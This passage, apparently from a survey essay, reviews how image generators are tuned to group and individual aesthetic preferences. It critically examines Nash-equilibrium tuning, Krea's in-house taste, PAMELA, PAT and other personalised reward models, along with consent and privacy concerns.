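PAL gives each person a consistent ranking, but a group's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose annotators rank a glossy image, a muted one and a plain snapshot from best to worst. A third of them choose the order glossy, muted, snapshot; another third choose muted, snapshot, glossy; and the rest choose snapshot, glossy, muted. Two-thirds then prefer glossy to muted, two-thirds muted to snapshot, and two-thirds snapshot to glossy.

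No set of scores can represent this. Each image wins half its comparisons overall, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, avoid the scale by having a generator compete with an earlier version of itself. Ideally, generator 1 tries to maximise, and generator 2 to minimise,

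P(image from 1 preferred to image from 2) − τ × KL₁ + τ × KL₂

where KL₁ and KL₂ are each generator's drift from the original and τ sets the penalty, like β in ordinary tuning. Training moves towards a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing its mix of images. In the circular example, a generator that started with equal shares of the three images would keep them.

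The equilibrium doesn't protect a minority when preferences aren't circular, though. If 62% of labels favour the glossy image over the muted one, the glossy image's chance of beating the generator's typical output is always 12 percentage points higher. Starting from equal shares, the equilibrium satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.12/τ

where p is the share of glossy images. With τ at 0.25, 62% of the images are glossy, and with τ at 0.02, more than 99% are, much as in ordinary tuning with a weak penalty.

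The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and report that their method consistently beat earlier ways of tuning on preferences. They replaced the exact objective, which is hard to calculate, with a simpler one that learns from the winner of each pair. The method could produce better results on average and still have lost the styles that a minority likes.

### Krea's chosen taste

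Krea, which makes image-generation tools, takes almost the opposite view and argues that developers shouldn't try to average people's tastes. In its write-up of Flux Krea, which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes at length, Krea says that legible text, correct anatomy and prompt-following have right answers, so more data from more people helps. For aesthetics, Krea considers it "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together".

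Its example is a user who loves high fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A developer could easily satisfy either one by tuning on that person's choices, but merging the choices gives a preference "not biased enough to make either party happy". According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's write-up, such compromises tend towards simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and a narrow range of colour, which is the "AI look" Krea wanted to avoid.

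Whether averaging rewards the compromise depends on how much people like it. Suppose half the annotators like a fashion photograph, half like a minimalist drawing, and a third image is a bland mixture of both. Bradley-Terry training ranks the images by their average share of comparisons won.

| | Strong dislike of the other style | Strong attachment to one's own style |
|---|---|---|
| People choose their favourite over the compromise | 80% | 95% |
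| People choose the compromise over the other group's favourite | 95% | 60% |
| Average share won by the compromise | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| Average share won by each favourite | 46% | 59% |

In the first case, the compromise gets the highest score although it is nobody's favourite, as Krea's argument predicts. In the second case, it gets the lowest score and the two favourites tie. Krea's claim therefore holds only if people dislike other styles more reliably than they prefer their own style to an inoffensive one. That seems plausible for many people, but measuring it would require annotators who judged all three kinds of image.

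Krea built Flux Krea from a version of FLUX.1 that Black Forest Labs, FLUX's developer, had not tuned for looks. *FLUX 1 Krea*, a vendor's summary, describes how the team fine-tuned it on hand-picked images that met the team's own aesthetic standards and on synthetic images from its earlier model, Krea 1. The fine-tuning set held fewer than a million images. ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human* reports that the team then tuned the generator on preference labels from people inside the company who understood the intended look.

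Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open generators in human preference assessments and matched the commercial FLUX1.1 [pro]. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it also followed requests for unconventional images better than the other models in its family. Its success with general raters is somewhat at odds with the idea that tastes can't be combined. But Krea may have won votes more by removing waxy skin and oversaturated textures, which few people want, than by satisfying a particular taste.

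Krea itself moved towards variety with its next generator, Krea 2. In announcing it, Krea (2026) criticised most image models for defaulting to something "polished, safe, and nice". In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues explain that they used aesthetic filters only to remove extremely poor images, since a filter may mistake deliberate motion blur for a fault. They also excluded AI-generated images from the initial training data because they found that even a small proportion biased the generator's output.

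In the final stage of tuning, Krea's team used separate rewards for aesthetics, prompt-following, legible text and freedom from defects. For prompt-following, the team broke each prompt into requirements that a model could check one by one. The aesthetic reward still came from preference data, including a final set of human labels collected entirely in house from people who knew the model's strengths and quirks. The team also tuned the mix of rewards, so Krea's staff influenced both the aesthetic score and how much it counted.

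Choosing the judges carefully didn't prevent narrowing. Krea 2 uses a separate language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, and the team tuned that model partly on the quality of the resulting images. Lee and colleagues warn that such a model can settle on "a single safe, high-reward house style". To counter this, they added a reward for visual differences between images made from the same prompt. When they reduced the weight of this reward too far during training, the images quickly became less varied.

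### An unnamed crowd or a named few

The obvious objection to Krea's approach is that it replaces an unnamed crowd with a few people whom users didn't choose. Users do know which company and researchers are responsible for the taste, whereas the voters behind Pick-a-Pic are unnamed. But Lee and colleagues don't say how many in-house labellers supplied that taste or describe their backgrounds.

How serious this is depends on what other generators are available. A magazine's picture editor also imposes a taste, but readers who dislike it can buy another magazine. *the rise of opinionated models* predicts that falling training costs will lead animation studios and others to build generators with their own looks. Many such generators could serve more tastes than one averaged generator. But if only a few companies can afford to build good ones, users will mostly choose between the tastes of those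 companies' staff.

Later users can also be unaware of a taste that was openly declared. Developers came to use the LAION predictor as a general measure of quality, although Schuhmann had chosen its form partly by eye. Flux Krea's users can read that it is opinionated, but someone who collects its images from the web to train another generator may not know where the look came from.

Even the word "opinionated" gives users little information. Black Forest Labs applies it to a generator that offers "diverse, visually interesting images", while Krea argues for biasing a generator towards a clear direction. A more useful label would describe the direction, perhaps with examples of images the labellers rejected.

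### When inclusion harms the people included

Wider panels and fairer scores are based on the assumption that people benefit when a generator reflects their taste or their culture's art. Taylor and colleagues warn that inclusion can also harm them, drawing on Anna Lauren Hoffmann's criticism of efforts to include marginalised communities in oppressive technologies.

Taylor and colleagues argue that when a filter scores a community's images highly, more of those images end up in training data, usually without anyone asking the people who made them. The independent artists and photographers whose work the LAION predictor favours may therefore be helping to build the tools that compete with them. Taylor and colleagues cite reporting that such artists have already lost jobs to image generators.

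The possible harm to women is more direct, because people use generators to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Taylor and colleagues expect filters that favour pictures of women to worsen this abuse, a reasonable concern that nobody has tested. They say they can't tell whether the commercial systems involved used LAION's data or predictor, and they call for research on how aesthetic filtering affects sexual imagery.

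Leaving people out also has drawbacks. The same paper cites earlier findings that generators struggle with Native American and Persian art, and a filter that gives such art low scores could make this worse. A community might reasonably want better pictures of its own traditions and still object to a company taking its artists' work to produce them.

Rapidata can include people in Kenya or Peru as judges, asking which picture they prefer, without collecting any pictures from them. But when a developer uses the resulting score to filter images from the web, the judges' taste helps decide whose work the developer takes.

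Consent can also differ between images and ratings. Taylor and colleagues found that the volunteers behind Simulacra Aesthetic Captions had agreed to the use of both. In LAION-Logos, the raters probably knew what their ratings were for, but the people who made the images had not agreed to their use. The members of the photography site behind AVA had not agreed to the use of either their images or their ratings.

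## Trials of scores fitted to one person

A score based on a wider panel or an openly chosen taste still doesn't match many people's own judgement. A personalised reward model predicts what one person will like from that person's earlier ratings or choices. Such models are noticeably better than a common score at predicting the taste of people whose ratings or choices they were trained on, but only slightly better for new users.

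### How PAMELA predicts a rating

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduced PAMELA, a dataset and a model trained on it. About 200 people rated 5,077 images made by FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. Each image has 15 raters, which gives about 70,000 ratings in total. Raters moved a slider between "bad" and "excellent" according to how beautiful they found an image and how much they liked it.

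The model takes in the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, the person's demographic details, and a list of numbers learned for that person. A small network combines these to predict the person's rating. Training adjusts the personal numbers until the predictions fit the person's actual ratings. If someone consistently rates dark photographs higher than other people of the same age do, their numbers will reflect that. The researchers also trained the model on LAPIS and PARA, the collections of rated artworks and photographs.

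A new user has no such numbers, so the model borrows them in three steps:

1. The newcomer rates 15 images. The model averages the numerical descriptions of those images, giving more weight to the ones with higher ratings.
2. It compares this average with the same average for every person in the training data and picks the five most similar people.
3. It blends those five people's personal numbers, using the weights

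weight of person n = exp(similarity of n / 0.1) / (the sum of exp(similarity / 0.1) over all five)

A person whose similarity to the newcomer is 0.9 counts 2.7 times as much in the blend as one whose similarity is 0.8. The result depends partly on which 15 images the newcomer saw. It would also be hard for a blend of five people to represent a taste that none of the 156 people in the training set had.

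### A gain of two percentage points

Maerten and colleagues tested the model on 27 people who were not in its training data. The existing scorers gave each image the same score for every person.

| Scorer | Rank correlation with a person's ratings | Pairs ranked as the person did |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.15 | 51.1% |
| ImageReward | 0.28 | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 0.40 | 64.3% |
| PAMELA | 0.45 | 66.3% |

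PAMELA gets about two more pairs right in every hundred than HPSv3. Personalisation may not account for all of that difference, because PAMELA, unlike HPSv3, was trained on ratings from the same platform and of the same kinds of images as the test pairs.

The reported result also comes from the setting that did best on the test data, which was 15 images from each newcomer. With five images, PAMELA ranked about 64% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than HPSv3, and with 20 or 25 it ranked about 65% correctly. More ratings should improve a profile, so the peak at 15 is probably partly luck.

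The researchers then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. The table gives rank correlations averaged over PAMELA, LAPIS and PARA.

| Version of the model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.556 | 0.498 |
| Without demographic details | 0.573 | 0.490 |
| Without personal numbers | 0.508 | 0.532 |

The personal numbers clearly improved predictions for known users, but the borrowed numbers made predictions worse for new users. Demographic details helped slightly with new users and hurt slightly with known ones.

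Maerten and colleagues suggest that a model without personal numbers relies more on demographics, which carry over better to new people. They didn't test a version with neither, so it's unclear whether the demographics help or the borrowed numbers are just noisy. They kept the complete model because it had the smallest gap between known and new users of all the personalised versions, although accuracy presumably matters more to a new user than the size of that gap.

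Image pairs that people disagree about give a more direct test. If one person prefers image A and another prefers image B, a score they share can be right about only one of them, so it gets 50%. PAMELA predicted 61% of such choices correctly for known users and 55% for new ones, so it captures some individual taste but still misses most of the differences between two people.

### Six people compare the images

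Maerten and colleagues also used the scoring model to change images. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2 generated an image from each, and the scoring model selected the best image. The language model then wrote new variations of that image's prompt, for up to five rounds.

Six people whose ratings had been in the training data made 7,650 comparisons of the results for 18 prompts. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings.

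| Image | Elo rating | Expected wins against the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the person judging | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimised for someone else in the study | 1038 | 53% |
| Original | 1016 | – |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimised with Q-Align, another common scorer | 922 | 37% |

People would choose an image made for them over one made for someone else about 54% of the time, which is a real but modest difference. Images made for someone else still achieved nearly half of the improvement over the originals. The difference from HPSv3 was larger, since people liked its images less than the originals.

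Thousands of comparisons by six people measure their tastes precisely but give little evidence of how anyone else would respond. The model also already had data from all six, so the study doesn't test its predictions for new people, which are weaker.

### Fifty weights per person

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on Pick-a-Pic. Its method, PAT, needs only a record of each person's choices, not ratings or demographic details.

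The researchers first had an AI model label 50,000 images for 512 attributes, such as art style, palette and mood. They compressed the attributes into 50 dimensions and trained an evaluator to score any image on each one. A person's score for an image is then

(g₁ + b₁)s₁ + (g₂ + b₂)s₂ + … + (g₅₀ + b₅₀)s₅₀

The s's are the image's scores on the 50 dimensions. The g's are weights that everyone shares, and the b's are how far the person's own weights differ from those. If one dimension measures gloss and has a shared weight of 1, someone with a b of −1.5 has a total weight of −0.5, so extra gloss lowers the image's overall score for them.

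PAT fits the weights to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and penalises large values of b, so the weights for someone with few recorded choices stay close to the shared weights. PAL also combines shared scores using personal weights, but each of its shared scores represents a whole taste rather than a visual quality, as in PAT.

Bai and colleagues took the 631 people with the most choices, set aside 50 choices from each, and fitted personal weights to the rest. PAT predicted about 77% of the set-aside choices, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. Personal weights improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points in every group, from people with 11–20 choices left for fitting to those with more than 60, so even a dozen or so choices seem to help.

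These people's choices had also helped train the evaluator. When the researchers kept the evaluator fixed, personal weights still reached 74.7%, compared with 65.9% for shared ones, so the gain doesn't depend on that extra training.

The way Bai and colleagues split the data is a bigger concern. They describe setting aside individual pairs for testing rather than whole prompts. Consecutive choices in Pick-a-Pic often share an image, because the app replaced only the rejected one. A person's preferred image could therefore appear in both the fitting data and the test data, and the weights might partly reflect that one image. Setting aside every choice for a given prompt would show how much of the gain remains.

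PAT can also guide a generator by adjusting its starting noise to raise the score fitted to one person. GPT-5.5 judged that images made this way matched the person's taste better than ordinary Stable Diffusion 3.5 images 63% of the time. Common scorers such as PickScore rated the two sets about equally, so the images hadn't simply moved towards general taste.

However, GPT-5.5 judged these images, and no user saw them. It wrote a profile of each person from ten of their choices, then compared the images with that profile, with instructions to ignore quality. An image could win by matching the profile even if the person would dislike it.

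### Comments, examples and written criteria

Other methods collect a person's taste in different ways, and some rely heavily on simulated people.

| Method | People behind the training data | People or models in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | About 200 real raters, plus those in LAPIS and PARA | 27 new people; six known people compared images |
| PAT | Real Pick-a-Pic users | 631 of the same users; GPT-5.5 judged generated images |
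| ViPer | 5,000 simulated people | 20 real people |
| PPD | Real Pick-a-Pic users; three scorers in a separate trial | GPT-4o judged images for 469 real users |
| PIGReward | Real Pick-a-Pic choices, with reasoning written by GPT-4o | Real users' choices, including 75 new records |

Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *ViPer*, ask people to say why they like or dislike a few images. A language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, and the system shifts the prompt's numerical representation:

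new prompt = prompt + β × (liked attributes − disliked attributes)

The user can set β with a slider, and at zero the image is not personalised at all.

The researchers had no collection of real comments to train on, so they created 5,000 simulated people, gave each a random set of likes and dislikes, and had GPT-4 write their comments. Real people's likes tend to go together in ways that a random set doesn't capture.

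Twenty people each commented on 8 to 20 images, then ranked eight images per prompt, one of which had been personalised for them. They ranked their own image first 86.1% of the time when the other seven were unpersonalised, and 65.4% of the time when the other seven had been personalised for other participants. Guessing would give 12.5%. The second result is better evidence because a personalised image stands out among unpersonalised ones. It is impressive for so little input, although participants may have recognised the style they had just asked for.

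Personalised preference fine-tuning (PPD) builds personalisation into the generator. In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model four of a person's past choices and fed its internal representation of them into the generator during tuning. They first had three scorers (CLIP, the LAION predictor and HPSv2) stand in for users, then used real users of Pick-a-Pic.

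GPT-4o chose PPD's images over the untuned generator's 83% of the time for known users and 78% of the time for new ones, though the paper's abstract gives 76% for new users. Ordinary preference tuning might also have beaten the untuned generator in many of these comparisons, and the paper reports no win rates for PPD against ordinary tuning for real users.

GPT-4o may also be an unreliable judge. Dang and colleagues found that it matched real users' choices 83% of the time, after they excluded pairs where its answer changed with the order of the images. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, found that GPT-4o matched only 47% of users' choices in Pick-a-Pic, no better than guessing.

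That second test may be flawed. PickScore got only 51% on it, compared with the 70.5% that Kirstain and colleagues measured on their own test set, so the lead that Lee and colleagues report for their model, PIGReward, is hard to interpret.

PIGReward writes an explanation of each of a person's past choices, uses these explanations to set criteria for that person, and scores two new images on each criterion. In an example Lee and colleagues publish with the model, the first image gets 8 for composition, 6 for lighting and 9 for detail, and the second gets 6, 8 and 7, so the first wins by 23 to 21. A user could read these reasons and object to them, which is impossible with a list of learned numbers.

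The model predicted about 64% of Pick-a-Pic choices and 85% of choices in a new dataset of 75 records from real people. To bring out disagreement, the researchers used open-ended prompts, showed four images for each that differed in style and content, and removed sets that seemed unlikely to divide people. The 85% figure therefore applies to choices where tastes differ visibly, and everyday choices between similar images would probably be harder to predict.

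### Midjourney's personal profiles

Midjourney already offers personalisation. In the early version described in Midjourney's *Personalization*, people ranked pairs of images on the website, then added a short code to a prompt to apply their taste. They could also apply another user's taste by entering that person's code. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, a setting from 0 to 1,000 controls the strength, and the effect changes subtly as a user rates more images.

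Midjourney later let each user keep several profiles. Users can also upload images to a moodboard for the generator to draw on. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs 40 ratings to start, should be "fairly stable" by 200 and still improves at 2,000. The company gives no measurements to support these figures. Further ratings hardly change a stable profile, but that doesn't show that the profile matches the person's taste.

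Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* announced a scrolling list of images to replace the one-against-one comparisons, which the company thought made some users anxious. Setting up a profile also became a requirement for using version 7, according to niji・journey's *How do I enable Personalization?*, a help page for the anime app that Midjourney makes with a partner. Midjourney kept those profiles working in version 8.

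### How accurate a personal score could be

No scorer can predict choices that a person makes at random. The women in Leder and colleagues' study would have repeated their choice between two abstract paintings about 75% of the time. If every pair is equally difficult, they would choose the painting they prefer 85% of the time, and a perfect scorer would be right on 85% of choices. But they would also repeat 75% of their choices if they always chose the same painting in half the pairs and chose at random in the rest. A perfect scorer would then be right on only 75% of choices.

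The ceiling for similar images therefore lies between 75% and 85%. PAMELA and PAT report no repeated judgements, so we can't tell how close their models come to it. PAT's 77% could be close to the best possible score on those pairs, or well below it.

Maerten and colleagues argue that much of PAMELA's modest accuracy is explained by near-ties, pairs of images to which a person gave similar marks. When they left these pairs out, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%, but HPSv3's also rose, and the gap between them widened only slightly. Near-ties can therefore explain why both scorers make many mistakes, but not why personalisation adds so little.

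### People without a history

A personalised model has nothing to learn from when someone has just signed up. To get started, PPD asks for only four choices, ViPer for comments on eight images, and Midjourney for 40 ratings, while PAT falls back on the shared weights. A newcomer's first few images therefore reflect the common taste, so it still matters whose choices produced it.

*PIPBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies personalisation from a few images that a person has liked. Its data draw on psychological and demographic profiles of both real and simulated users. A simulated user built from a profile is likely to behave as people expect someone of that age or sex to behave, so a model that does well on such users may have learned the stereotype.

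PAMELA shows how this could also happen with real data. When Maerten and colleagues steered images towards the average taste of an age group, the images for younger people came out more saturated. They conclude that common scorers favour saturated colour because the scorers have overfitted to the tastes of dominant groups of annotators. Most of HPDv3's paid annotators were under 40, which would fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't test it. They also don't report asking younger people whether they preferred the more saturated images.

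Higashi found that people's taste in art revealed almost nothing about their age or sex, which suggests that age and sex would also be poor predictors of taste. In PAMELA's tests, dropping demographic details lowered the rank correlation for new users by only 0.008. That small loss is worth accepting to avoid guessing a person's taste from their age or nationality. Dang and colleagues avoid such details because people may describe themselves inaccurately or give the answers they think others want.

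### What a profile reveals

Bai and colleagues warn that a person's history and even the learned weights may reveal sensitive information, and call on developers to protect both. The other studies suggest the concern is justified. Higashi, for example, could use 40 of a person's ratings of faces to predict well whether they preferred men's or women's faces.

To check that their representation captured individual taste, Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of 300 users had made a set of four choices. The right person was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. The prompts probably helped the classifier, since people tend to return to the same subjects. But if four choices can narrow 300 people to 16, removing names from a preference dataset may not keep its contributors anonymous.

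### Narrower for one person, wider for everyone

A personal score can narrow what that person sees more than a common score would. In the earlier tuning example, a generator that initially produced both images equally often went on to produce the glossy lighthouse 73% of the time with β at 0.5. People in group 1 choose the glossy image 90% of the time, so a score fitted to one of them has a gap between the images of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The same tuning would give that person the glossy image 99% of the time, although they prefer the muted one in a tenth of comparisons.

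For someone in group 2, who picks the glossy image only 20% of the time, a personal score would cut the share of glossy images to 6%. Across both groups, the generator would produce more muted lighthouses than before, but each person would see less variety.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences. The available remedies leave the decision to the user. Users can weaken personalisation or turn it off with ViPer's slider or Midjourney's strength setting, and Midjourney's users can also switch between profiles or borrow someone else's. These controls help only people who notice that their images have become alike. None of these studies followed users long enough to see whether their taste narrowed along with their images.

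Personalisation also leaves some choices the same for everyone. PAT's 50 dimensions come from the list of attributes that Salehi and colleagues compiled for ViPer by asking several language models, and they admit that the list may not cover everything. A person's ratings can give any of those dimensions more or less weight, but they can't make the scorer account for a quality that the dimensions don't capture.
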